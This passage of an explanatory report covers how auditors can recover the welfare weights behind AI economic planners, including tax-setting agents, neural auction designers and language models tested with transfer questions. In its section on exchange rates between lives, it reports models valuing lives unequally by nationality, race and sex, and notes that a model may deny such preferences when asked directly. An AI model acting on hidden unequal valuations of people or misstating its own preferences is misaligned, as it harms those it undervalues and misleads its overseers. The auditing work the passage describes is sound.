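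*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended this approach to simulated networks of people who share several overlapping pools. Its planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini index of about 0.3, compared with 0.65 under proportional sharing. Oin, Zou and Wang also reduced the planner to a simpler rule based on how many connections each person has. No humans took part, so it's unclear whether real people would respond the same way.

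When people design the redistribution themselves, they also tend to reward contributors. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 groups of five play a similar game, and most groups voted every round on how to divide the fund. Average contributions were 6.99 out of 10 when voting was free and 3.88 in groups that had no vote and always shared equally. But abstention rose from 2.4% when voting was free to 40% when it cost three units of money. Democratic AI's simulated players always vote, but in a system trained on real ballots, people who never vote would have zero weight, and those who vote 60% of the time would have 60% of the weight they would have if they always voted.

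Repeated elections can also make the weights unstable. In an experiment from *LLM Economist* (2025), a hundred simulated citizens run by language models elected a tax planner every year. The planner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the tax schedule. Weights recovered from one year's schedule would be of little use for predicting the next year's.

### What a price implies about buyers

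A system trained on revenue also has weights, and its prices can show what they are. Suppose a seller with no costs offers a good at price P to buyers whose values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fraction 1 − P of them buy, so revenue per potential buyer is P(1 − P). Buyers' surplus, meaning what the good is worth to them minus what they pay, is (1 − P)²/2. If the seller gives this surplus a weight of L relative to revenue, the objective is

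P(1 − P) + L(1 − P)²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best price, and rearranging gives the weight that a price implies:

P = (1 − L)/(2 − L)

L = (1 − 2P)/(1 − P)

A price of 1/2 therefore implies a weight of zero on buyers, and a price of 1/3 implies a weight of 1/2. The table scales the buyers' values to run from $0 to $100.

| Price | Revenue per potential buyer | Buyers' surplus per potential buyer | Implied L |
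| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | $24.00 | $8.00 | −0.5 |
| $50 | $25.00 | $12.50 | 0 |
| $33.33 | $22.22 | $22.22 | 0.5 |
| $25 | $18.75 | $28.13 | 0.67 |
| $0 | $0 | $50.00 | 1 or more |

Buyers still benefit at a price of $50, but only because the seller can't tell who would pay more. A price of $60 is worse for both buyers and the seller, so it implies a negative weight on buyers, just as a tax rate above the revenue-maximizing one implies a negative weight on the people taxed.

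For other patterns of demand, let c be the cost of supplying one unit and ε the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Then

L = 1 − ε × (P − c)/P

In the example, ε is 1 at a price of $50. If each unit costs the seller $20, the same price implies a weight of 0.4 instead of zero. An auditor who doesn't know the cost can therefore mistake a seller that gives moderate weight to its buyers' welfare for one that ignores it.

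The meaning of L also depends on who receives the revenue. If a government shares it equally among the population, a dollar of revenue has the average weight of one, and L is the buyers' welfare weight. If a company keeps it, L is the buyers' weight relative to the shareholders'.

### Auctions designed by neural networks

Researchers have trained neural networks to design auctions since at least 2017, mostly to maximize revenue. Economists worked out the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item in 1981, but auctions of several items are much harder to solve. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) introduced RegretNet, which uses one network to decide who wins and another to decide what they pay. Its auctions earned very close to the maximum revenue in cases where that maximum is known.

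*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) describes RegretNet's training target, which combines revenue with a penalty for regret. Regret is the most a bidder could gain by lying about what the items are worth to them. RegretNet also never charges bidders more than the value they report for the items.

The penalty gives no weight to bidders' money, though it might look like concern for them. Suppose the auctioneer pays a bidder one dollar whatever they bid. The bidder gains a dollar whether they lie or tell the truth, so regret stays the same, while revenue falls by a dollar. The weight on bidders is therefore zero, as it is for the seller who charges $50. Bidders benefit from the two rules only because the rules limit how much the auctioneer can take from them.

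A related design is easier to misread because its "bidder weights" can be mistaken for welfare weights. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) describes auctions that multiply each person's bid by a learned weight and choose the outcome with the highest weighted total, after some further adjustments. Unlike RegretNet's auctions, they give bidders no incentive to lie about what an item is worth to them. Suppose Ann bids $100 for an item and Ben bids $50. With equal weights, Ann wins and pays $50. If Ben's weight is raised to 1.5, Ann still wins but pays $75, because Ben's bid now counts as $75. The higher weight costs Ann $25 and brings Ben nothing. When the training target is revenue, the bidder weights are used to make bidders compete, and the welfare weight on both Ann and Ben is still zero.

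Some newer designers keep the same objective. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) compares its auctions with RegretNet's on revenue and finds that RegretNet performs worse with three or more bidders. An imperfect search like this can distort the recovered weights. In the earlier example, a program that stopped at a price of $45 would earn only 1% less than the maximum, but the formula would give buyers a weight of 0.18. The auditor should therefore check the training target before treating a small positive weight as evidence that the system was trained to benefit buyers.

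Other projects aim at something besides revenue. *ProportionNet* (2020) balances revenue against fairness. Tacchetti and colleagues describe networks that give the items to whoever values them most and return as much of the payments as possible to the bidders. But measuring value by bids gives everyone's dollars equal weight, as conventional cost-benefit analysis does.

### Market design with unequal weights

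*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a 2026 survey, dates the arrival of distributional goals in this part of market design to 2021, when Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour published *Redistribution through Markets*. Their paper studies a market where people differ in how much they value a good and how much they value money. The designer sees only what people are willing to pay, which is the value they place on the good divided by the value they place on money. A low offer might come from someone who doesn't want the good much or from someone who is poor. The designer therefore gives each level of willingness to pay a weight equal to the average value that people at that level place on a dollar.

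The best policy depends on where the inequality is. If sellers are poorer than buyers on average, or the reverse, the designer can charge buyers more than sellers receive and pay the difference to the poorer side as a lump sum. If inequality is high among the buyers or among the sellers, and willingness to pay is a good indicator of who is poor, it can be better to control prices and ration the good.

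An example shows how much inequality this takes. A city has 80 permits for 100 residents, whose values for a permit are spread evenly between $0 and $100. It shares any revenue equally. At a price of $20, 80 people buy a permit and the city raises $1,600. Alternatively, the city could keep selling permits for $20 but also offer a free lottery with a 50% chance of winning one. The 60 people with values above $40 still prefer to pay. The other 40 enter the lottery for the remaining 20 permits. The effects are:

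- The city loses $400 in revenue, because 20 fewer people pay.
- The 20 people with values between $20 and $40 gain $100 in total. They used to keep $10 each on average after paying, and now have half a chance of a permit worth $30.
- The 20 people with values below $20 also gain $100 in total, since each has half a chance of a permit worth $10 on average.

The lottery gives $200 of benefits to these 40 people and costs everyone $400 in total, so it raises welfare only if the 40 have an average weight above 2. If they do, the lottery helps because it directs benefits to people with little money, whom the city has no other way to identify. With equal weights, it would waste $200 by giving permits to some people who value them less than others do.

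The same threshold applies to a price floor for sellers. Suppose a city needs 20 of 100 people for a day's work, and the lowest pay they would accept is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The city can hire 20 people at $20 each, or it can offer $40 and choose randomly among the 40 people who apply. The higher wage costs an extra $400 and makes the applicants $200 better off in total, so it is justified only if their average weight is above 2.

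An auditor can use this argument to infer limits on the weights from an optimizer's choice. If an optimizer in this setting chooses the lottery over the plain price, the 40 people have an average weight above 2. If it chooses the plain price, their average weight is at most 2, which is consistent with equal weights. This second conclusion holds only if the optimizer could have offered a lottery.

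The argument also assumes that people with low willingness to pay have high weights. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) considers goods for which those who most need help are willing to pay the most. A lottery for people with low willingness to pay would miss them. The best program instead subsidises the good so generously that nobody who receives the subsidy buys more of it privately. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) likewise treats demand for a good as information about people's weights. An auditor therefore needs data on who buys the good, and can't assume that the lowest bidders are the poorest.

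Software that charges different groups of customers different prices can also be checked for hidden welfare weights. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) studies a designer who gives less weight to consumers with a higher willingness to pay. Under the designer's best policy, whenever someone buys at a given price, at least one buyer with a higher willingness to pay faces a price at least as high. No weights of this kind can explain a pricing system that charges its highest prices only to the customers with the lowest willingness to pay.

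## Testing which weights a language model applies when it designs policy

Some researchers now use a language model as the planner by describing the economy in a prompt and asking for tax rates. The welfare weights behind those rates can come from the objective in the prompt or from tendencies the model acquired in training. An auditor needs to know which, because an operator can rewrite the prompt, but the tendencies stay until the operator retrains or replaces the model.

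### The LLM Economist

*LLM Economist*, whose elections appeared in the previous section, mostly uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as both the planner and the 100 simulated workers. A tax year goes as follows:

1. The planner receives the distribution of incomes and well-being, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. It replies with a change of up to 20 percentage points in each tax rate.
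2. Over 128 steps, the workers choose how many hours to work. Each has a skill level based on US census data and a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success. Their prompts include feedback on whether the last change in hours made them better or worse off.
3. The program divides the revenue equally, calculates social welfare and adds the score to the planner's next prompt.

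The models' parameters never change, so all the learning happens through the prompts. In a published example, the planner's prompt contains an instruction to maximise "SWF", followed by the best rates so far and their score. A model can follow this instruction without information about whose welfare the score measures, so the welfare weights probably come mostly from the scoring code.

That code adds up each worker's well-being divided by the worker's income before tax, much like the AI Economist's inverse-income objective. This can raise the score when people work less. Suppose a tax increase leads someone to work less, and their earnings fall from $40,000 to $20,000 and their well-being from 100 to 80. Their contribution to the score rises from 0.0025 to 0.004, although they are worse off and produce less. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the published run, so this probably had little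 effect there.

The main experiment adds a second, less obvious set of weights. A language model reads each worker's persona and judges whether the worker is satisfied with the taxes. Dissatisfied workers lose a fixed amount of well-being, and the loss is large enough that a rate one bracket out of line halves their well-being. In one example, an entrepreneur is satisfied only if they keep at least 65 cents of the next dollar they earn. Cutting their marginal rate from 36% to 34% could raise the score a lot while saving them little money. People with strong views about taxes get extra weight near the rates where their opinion changes.

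With these workers and the seven US brackets, the model's schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal schedule, and a tuned Saez schedule scored 114% higher. The 93% gain shows that the model can improve a score by trial and error, but not that the US schedule is poor, because Congress never designed it to maximise this score. Some of the gain probably comes from satisfying the personas' opinions. The percentage also depends on the scale's zero point, as with the AI Economist's 8% gain.

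The researchers got the second figure by starting from the model's own schedule, trying a grid of changes and keeping the one with the highest welfare, so it isn't an independent benchmark. It shows that the model's schedule could be improved by about 11%, but not that Saez's formula would have found the improvement without that starting point. In a simpler version with three brackets, they calculated the Saez schedule from a regression, again starting from the model's solution, and this schedule also beat the model's. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions.

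In the three-bracket version, the model set lower rates than the Saez schedule throughout. An auditor who applied the inverse-optimum method would conclude that the model gave high earners more weight than the objective did. Poor search seems a likelier explanation for at least much of the gap. In a comparison of planners, Llama reached 90% of the maximum welfare and GPT-4o 98%. Removing one sentence that encouraged the planner to settle on good rates lowered its result from 85% to 63%, though the objective stayed the same.

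### TaxAgent

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the objective. Their planner receives the income and wealth of 50 simulated households, its own past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. They then prompt it to "build a society that you consider best for society" and give it total freedom over the rates. It must reply with seven numbers and no explanation.

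The households are also language models. Each month, a household's prompt describes its job, expected pay, savings, prices and taxes, and the model replies with how willing the household is to work and how much of its money it will spend. Every quarter, the model reviews its past decisions.

Wang and colleagues present this approach as avoiding "contentious welfare calculations". But the planner still has to decide who pays, so the welfare judgement has only moved from a formula into the model. They also need a formula to evaluate the results, and they use equality multiplied by average wealth. With 50 households, this gives a dollar of wealth a weight of 1.98 for the poorest household and 0.02 for the richest. Because the score counts wealth, a household that spends money on essential goods lowers the score unless someone else saves that money.

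Over 120 months, the planner did about as well as the US and Saez schedules at first, and better than both in the last 40 months. Its prompt didn't tell it to maximise the score, although the equality and productivity figures there were a strong hint. The result shows that the schedules one model chose did well by one standard. It doesn't identify the model's weights, because many schedules could get a similar score. For the same reason, the similar results that Wang and colleagues got with two other models don't show that all three had the same weights.

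The simulated households may also be unrealistic. The economy without taxes had the lowest productivity and more than 10% unemployment, compared with 2% to 5% under the three tax systems. Wang and colleagues see this result as an advantage over traditional models. But people usually have more reason to work when they keep all their pay, so the households' answers may reflect how the model reacts to the prompt more than how people respond to taxes.

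### Planners that can test their policies

Two planners from late 2026 use simulators to predict a policy's effects. *Economic World Model* (2026) compares a language model that sets policy directly with one that first tests its proposals in a simulation. Both have the same objective, GDP, which counts every dollar equally. In the tax task, the model with the simulator earned about 6% more total reward and generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes.

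As with Democratic AI's two planners, the different policies needn't come from different weights. The direct model may have underestimated how much higher taxes would reduce GDP, although the comparison can't rule out that it also tended to favour redistribution.

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) puts a language model inside six macroeconomic simulators of the kind central banks use. The model chooses a policy action each turn and receives an economic reward. If developers train a model on such rewards, the objective becomes part of its parameters, so deleting it from the prompt won't remove it. An auditor then needs the training reward as well as the prompt.

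### The transfer test

A simpler way to measure a model's weights is to give it choices whose consequences are fixed, so that it has nothing to predict. Suppose A earns $80,000 a year and B earns $20,000. The auditor asks whether a program should take $100 from A if B receives a certain amount and the rest is lost in administration. If the model agrees only when B receives at least $40, then

40 × (B's weight) = 100 × (A's weight)

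so it values B's dollar 2.5 times as much as A's. The amounts should be small compared with the two incomes, and the question should say where the missing money goes, because the model might otherwise assume that the government spends it on something useful.

Economists run similar experiments with people. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) asked MBA students to redistribute earnings between two workers, and varied whether the earnings came from luck or performance and whether redistribution had a cost. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models $100 to divide with another player. In one version, the other player receives only 25 cents of each dollar given, so a model that gives anything away values the other player's first dollar at least four times as much as its own. When testing a model as a planner, it seems better to have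 it divide money between two other people, since it's unclear what money would mean to a language model.

Models don't always give the same answer, so the auditor repeats each question. Suppose a model is asked 100 times at each amount and agrees this often:

| B receives | Times the model agrees |
| --- | --- |
| $20 | 6 |
| $30 | 24 |
| $40 | 50 |
| $50 | 71 |
| $80 | 94 |

The auditor fits an S-shaped curve to these answers:

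P(agree) = 1/(1 + (m/x)^s)

Here x is the amount B receives, m is the amount at which the model agrees half the time, and s measures how sharply its answers change around that point. The best fit has m = 40 and s = 4, so the ratio of the weights is 100/40, or 2.5. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 2.4 to 2.6.

This interval covers only the randomness in answers to one wording. If the auditor writes ten versions of the question and the ratios typically differ by about 30%, the interval for the average ratio widens to between 2.0 and 3.1. For a single new wording, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.1. This range matters most to someone who plans to use the model with an untested prompt.

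Some answers may not depend on the amounts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates such lapses together with a model's preferences and the precision of its choices. The auditor can do the same in the transfer test by letting the curve level off below 100% and above 0%. If one prompt contains several questions, the answers may influence each other, which can make the intervals too narrow.

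To get a curve of weights, the auditor holds A's income at $80,000 and varies B's. The following results are hypothetical. The intervals account for differences in wording, and the last column rescales the weights to average one in a population with equal numbers of people at each income.

| B's income | B must receive | B's weight relative to A's (95% interval) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
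| $10,000 | $25 | 4.0 (3.2 to 5.0) | 2.06 |
| $20,000 | $40 | 2.5 (2.0 to 3.1) | 1.29 |
| $40,000 | $63 | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) | 0.82 |
| $80,000 | $100 | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.51 |
| $160,000 | $160 | 0.63 (0.5 to 0.8) | 0.32 |

The $80,000 row is a useful check because A and B have the same income. If the model still approves the transfer only when B gets at least $125, it may be biased against taking money from anyone, which would make B's weight look too low in every row.

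The auditor can correct for this by also asking about transfers from B to A. Suppose the model takes $100 from A if B gets at least $40, but takes $100 from B only if A gets at least $400. The first answer implies a ratio of 2.5 and the second a ratio of 4. If the reluctance raises both amounts by the same percentage, dividing $400 by $40 cancels it out and gives the square of the ratio, so the ratio is √10, or about 3.2.

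### Separating the prompt from the model

The transfer test measures the weights in one prompt. To find out where they come from, the auditor repeats it under different conditions:

- Change the objective. In one version, the prompt says to count everyone's dollars equally. In others, it says to count B's dollar as worth two or four of A's.
- Remove the objective and ask only what the program should do.
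- Reword the question without changing its meaning.
- Swap the order in which A and B appear, and swap their labels.
- Give the same questions to other models.

Suppose the stated ratios are 1, 2 and 4, and the test recovers ratios of 1.5, 2.1 and 3. These results fit the formula

recovered ratio = 1.5 × (stated ratio)^0.5

The multiplier and the exponent would both be 1 if the model followed the prompt exactly, and the exponent would be 0 if it ignored the prompt. An exponent of 0.5 means the model responds only partly to the stated objective. The formula is the geometric mean of the stated ratio and 2.25, so 2.25 is an estimate of the model's own tendency. The estimate is more convincing if the test also gives about 2.25 with the objective removed.

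Arithmetic errors could produce a similar pattern. Under an instruction to maximise total income, the model should reject any transfer in which B receives less than $100. If it accepts one in which B receives $40, the auditor can ask it to calculate total income with and without the transfer. If the model gets the totals right and still accepts, it is departing from the instruction. If it gets them wrong, it may simply have made an arithmetic error.

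The same design can reveal weights that no stated objective would justify. If A and B have the same income and differ only in nationality or sex, any gap between their weights that remains after the tester swaps their order comes from the model or from something else in the prompt.

### How models share out work and money

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent benchmarks, tests how language models share out work. In it, 20 language models assigned tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability. Fairness is one minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient gets, and efficiency is the number of successes relative to cost. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. The table compares two of the models with three simple rules.

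| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give each task to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Give tasks to those with the best record | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Assign tasks at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation, meaning that the models favour total output over equality. The models did distribute tasks much less equally than random assignment would. But none came close to the efficiency of the second rule, so their choices don't look like those of a planner that cares only about output. GPT-5 was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, and a trade-off between the two goals can't explain that difference.

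A better explanation for some of this inequality is that the models misjudged who was good at the tasks. Each model started with public ratings of the recipients, and Shi and colleagues found that the low-scoring models relied too much on these ratings rather than on actual results. A planner can therefore neglect people because it underestimates what they would achieve, even if it weights everyone equally.

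The models' choices also changed with the instructions. When DeepSeek-V3 was limited to a one-sentence explanation, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An operator who limits the length of answers to save money could therefore change the effective weights. Across ten models, promising a reward for equal distributions or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average and reduced efficiency.

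*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on problems of dividing goods. Unlike the people, the models mostly chose efficient allocations, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the payoffs were very unequal. They rarely chose equal payoffs. This is weak evidence that they gave the worse-off a low weight, because in all but one of the problems equal payoffs were inefficient, so someone could have gained without anyone else losing. A model that gave everyone a positive weight would never choose equal payoffs in those problems, however much it favoured the worse-off.

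Games in which the model is a player give another kind of evidence. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the aversion of Gemma, an open model from Google, to having less than another player (0.454) and to having more (0.542). In people, the first number is usually larger. Under the standard formula for these preferences, Gemma gives the other player's dollar about 1.2 times the weight of its own when it is ahead, and a negative weight when it is behind. A planner that divides money between other people is neither ahead nor behind, so these numbers may not apply to policy design.

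### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed evidence concerns lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which implied state of the world they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and gave each outcome a utility score that best explained the answers. For outcomes such as saving N people from a given country, they fitted a curve:

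U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility to the model as one life in the other. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small errors. Suppose one life in Japan has a utility of 2.3 and the American curve has b = 0. Matching that utility takes 10 American lives if a is 1, but 100 if a is 0.5. The order of the countries may therefore be more reliable than the size of the gaps. The transfer test avoids this problem by finding the point of indifference directly.

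Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* later applied a similar method to newer models, comparing how they valued lives by race and sex. It found that only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian on both. The objections to the original method apply here too.

Critics objected that the original question doesn't clearly present the outcomes as alternatives. A model could read them as two pieces of news and judge what each implies about the world. When one critic reworded the question to make the choice explicit, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) shows that adding or removing a neutral option can also greatly change a model's apparent cultural preferences.

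The researchers replied that the two wordings describe different situations, so the answers needn't match. They said they had added "who would otherwise die" to check whether differences in health care explained the results, and that the utilities barely changed. But they agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting a model reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one. Their reply defends the results as a measurement of answers to a particular question, but gives much less support to the claim that GPT-4o would trade lives at those rates if it were making policy.

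Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no surrounding task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. A shift of this size could turn a ratio of 2.5 in the transfer test into almost equal weights.

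In a related test on countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for one model, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of its answers. An audit that only rewords the question would therefore miss most of the variation. The models in this study reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't remove the effect of context. Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether the context changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what the user wanted.

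It's also unclear how far such answers affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the quality of models' work for outcomes with high and low fitted utility, including lives saved in different countries, and found no overall difference across 8,400 comparisons. This is some evidence that models don't work harder for the people they rank higher, but a model designing policy can favour someone through the tax rates it picks without working harder.

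The planner's own context is the most relevant one for an audit. The auditor should therefore add the transfer questions to the prompt the planner uses, keep the same model version, economic data, stated objective and limit on reasoning, and repeat the questions whenever the operator changes any of these.

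## Testing whether the recovered weights can be trusted

The methods for recovering weights all assume that the policy is nearly optimal for some objective. They produce weights even when it isn't, so a badly trained planner's mistakes can look like concern for the rich or the poor. Before treating recovered weights as a system's values, an auditor needs to rule out several other explanations.

### A planner that stopped too early

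Welfare changes slowly near the best policy, so a planner can get almost the highest possible score with tax rates that imply weights quite different from its own. In the earlier top-rate example, 40% is the best rate if top earners have a weight of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose a planner with this objective stops at 35%. This lowers social welfare by about $2,800 per top earner, less than 1% of the $400,000 each would pay at the 40% rate. But an auditor who assumes 35% is the best rate would recover a weight of 0.60.

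The AI Economist's tax schedule changed in this way during training. Zheng and colleagues found that between 250 million and a billion steps, the planner raised its rates on incomes below 9 coins and between 39 and 160 coins, while pre-tax incomes barely shifted. At a given elasticity, lower rates imply higher weights on the people who pay them, so an auditor using the earlier schedule would have inferred a higher weight on high earners than one using the later schedule, although the planner's objective never changed.

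Repeating the training shows how much the learned tax schedule depends on chance. Zheng and colleagues trained 80 planners from different random starting points in 12 settings, which combined six versions of the economy with the two objectives. The median distance between two schedules was 0.15 within a setting and 0.57 between settings. If this is the Euclidean distance across the seven rates, 0.15 equals a gap of about 6 percentage points in every bracket, and 0.57 a gap of about 22 points. In the top-rate example, moving from 40% to 46% lowers the implied weight from 0.5 to about 0.35, so even runs within the same setting can imply noticeably different weights.

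The 0.57 doesn't measure the effect of the objective alone, because many of those pairs also differ in the map or the number of workers. Agreement between runs shows only that the training is repeatable, because all 80 planners went through the same training procedure and could share the same mistake.

An auditor who can run the simulation can check more directly by moving one rate up or down a step, letting the simulated workers adapt, and recalculating the planner's score. If the score rises by more than the random variation between runs, the original schedule didn't maximize it. An auditor who has only the schedule can look for negative weights, which may indicate the same problem.

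### Training a planner on known weights

A recovery test checks the search and the audit method together. The auditor trains new planners on weights chosen in advance and sees whether the audit finds them:

1. Write down several sets of weights, such as equal weights, inverse-income weights and a set that favours people in the middle.
2. Train planners on each set from at least five random starting points, using the same code, training length and permitted policies as the system under audit.
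3. Give the resulting schedules and incomes to a colleague who doesn't know the weights, and ask the colleague to recover them.
4. Compare the recovered weights with the true ones. The average error shows the bias, and the spread shows how far to trust a single run.

Suppose five planners trained on a weight of 0.5 for top earners choose top rates of 35%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 45%. The audit recovers weights of 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.37. Their average is almost exactly right, but a single run can be off by 0.13. If the same audit gives a weight of 0.4 for the real system, the auditor can't rule out a true weight of 0.5.

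Weighting everyone's dollars equally is a useful control, because in a simple economy without trade between workers the best marginal tax rate is then zero at every income. A planner that can't set rates below zero can only err by setting them too high, so its mistakes will tend to look like a preference for redistribution. Running the planner with equal weights shows how large this false preference is.

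Zheng and colleagues came close to a recovery test when they checked their planner against Saez's formula in the simpler economy. But they didn't recover the weights from the planner's tax schedule, which would have tested the audit method too. Success in the simpler economy is also weak evidence that the search works in Gather-Trade-Build, where no formula gives the right answer.

### When the best policy is off limits

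Zheng and colleagues describe their learned taxes as approximately optimal only within a fixed set of permitted policies. Such limits can distort the recovered weights, and the clearest sign of distortion is a tax rate at the edge of the permitted range.

If the law caps the top rate at 40% and the planner chooses 40%, the formula gives top earners a weight of 0.5. But a planner that gave them no weight would also choose 40%, because the cap rules out its best rate of 57%. The schedule therefore shows only that the weight is at most 0.5. Similarly, if the planner sets a rate of zero and can't go lower, the formula gives an average weight of one for everyone above that income, but the true average could be higher.

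A ban on a policy instrument is harder to spot. Suppose a planner gives people with children a weight of 1.5 and everyone else a weight of 1, regardless of income, but isn't allowed to pay child benefits. If 60% of people on $30,000 have children and 20% of people on $60,000 do, the average weights at those incomes are 1.3 and 1.1. An auditor could easily mistake the higher average at $30,000 for concern about low incomes. If the planner could pay child benefits, it would have less reason to tax the two incomes differently.

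Researchers can check for the influence of either kind of limit by relaxing it and retraining the planner. If the recovered weights change, the original weights partly reflected that limit.

### People and costs missing from the model

An extra dollar for people whom the simulation leaves out adds nothing to the objective's score, so their effective weight is zero. An auditor can't detect this from the recovered weights. Suppose 20 people in every 100 are retired or too ill to work, and the simulation contains only the other 80. The auditor recovers weights that average one among the 80. Rescaled to average one across all 100, the weights of those 80 people average 1.25, and the remaining 20 have weights of zero.

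Everyone in Gather-Trade-Build can work, so the planner never has to weigh the workers' interests against those of someone who can't earn. Workers also can't hide income from the tax authority, which removes one drawback of high rates. These simplifications would matter if anyone applied the AI Economist's tax schedule to a real country.

Missing costs have the same effect. Suppose a parent keeps $15 from an extra hour of work and spends $10 of it on childcare. If the simulation leaves out childcare, the planner counts a gain of $15 instead of $5 and probably also overestimates how willing parents are to work longer hours.

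To find omissions, the auditor has to compare the simulated population with census data, group by group, and list the costs that people in each group face. The auditor can then add the largest missing group and retrain the planner to see how much that group's absence affected the policy.

The auditor's own model can be wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slight error in a model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred goal. The top-rate example showed that this can happen with taxes, where a slight error in the assumed elasticity can greatly change the inferred welfare weights.

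### Telling goals from mistakes

Even a perfect record of a planner's behaviour would leave its goals uncertain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a decision maker into a goal and a decision procedure, which turns the goal into behaviour. It proves that for any goal and any behaviour, some procedure would turn that goal into that behaviour. The proof uses a procedure that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour.

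Their subject is machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to a tax planner. A top rate of 40% could come from any of these programs:

- a perfect optimizer that gives top earners a weight of 0.5
- an optimizer that gives them a weight of zero and stops 17 points short of its best rate
- a program that always answers 40%, whatever its goal
- a program that looks for the worst policy according to an objective with every sign reversed

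Armstrong and Mindermann show that the auditor can't find the true goal by choosing the simplest explanation, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the procedure. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a program that just stores the behaviour needs little else, so it is among the shortest. Reversing all the signs adds almost nothing to a program's length, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one. They also expect a realistic account of human biases to be longer than the trivial explanations because it would need many extra details, but they argue for this without proving it.

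Observing more behaviour may not help either. Watching a decision maker in enough different environments can reveal its goal, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its choices, but only if it always chooses perfectly. If it makes systematic mistakes, its goal can remain ambiguous however many environments the auditor observes.

A related problem affects methods that allow for random errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. Both often use the same formula, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value. Economists usually assume that people choose perfectly and that apparent randomness comes from reasons the analyst can't observe. In inverse reinforcement learning, the formula instead represents a preference for some randomness.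 Björkegren and colleagues' ranking method uses a formula of this kind. When a household ranks higher than its estimated gains and weight would predict, the method can't distinguish an official's mistake from a response to a need missing from the data.

Some explanations can still be more plausible than others. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable decision, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. The inverse-optimum method's assumption of near-perfect optimization is one example, and the ranking method also needs its exclusion restriction.

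*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knows both the behaviour and the decision procedure can deduce the goal. This seems right as long as different goals lead to different behaviour. If a program always answers 40% whatever its goal, an auditor who knows this still can't deduce the goal.

An auditor of software has an advantage over someone who studies people, because the recovery test measures the decision procedure directly. The auditor can train planners on many sets of known weights, learn which schedule each set produces, including the effects of the planners' mistakes, and then look for the sets that produce the observed schedule. If planners trained on a weight of zero regularly stop at 40%, the auditor will see this in the test results. If several sets produce the same schedule, the auditor should report all of them.

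Reading the code can also show which goal produced a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is stronger. Or she may want Bob to win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. She calls in both cases, but if her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, her goal is clearly to win. This method works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, which an auditor should check, as the AI Economist's "utilitarian" objective shows.

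### When an AI agent chooses how much someone works

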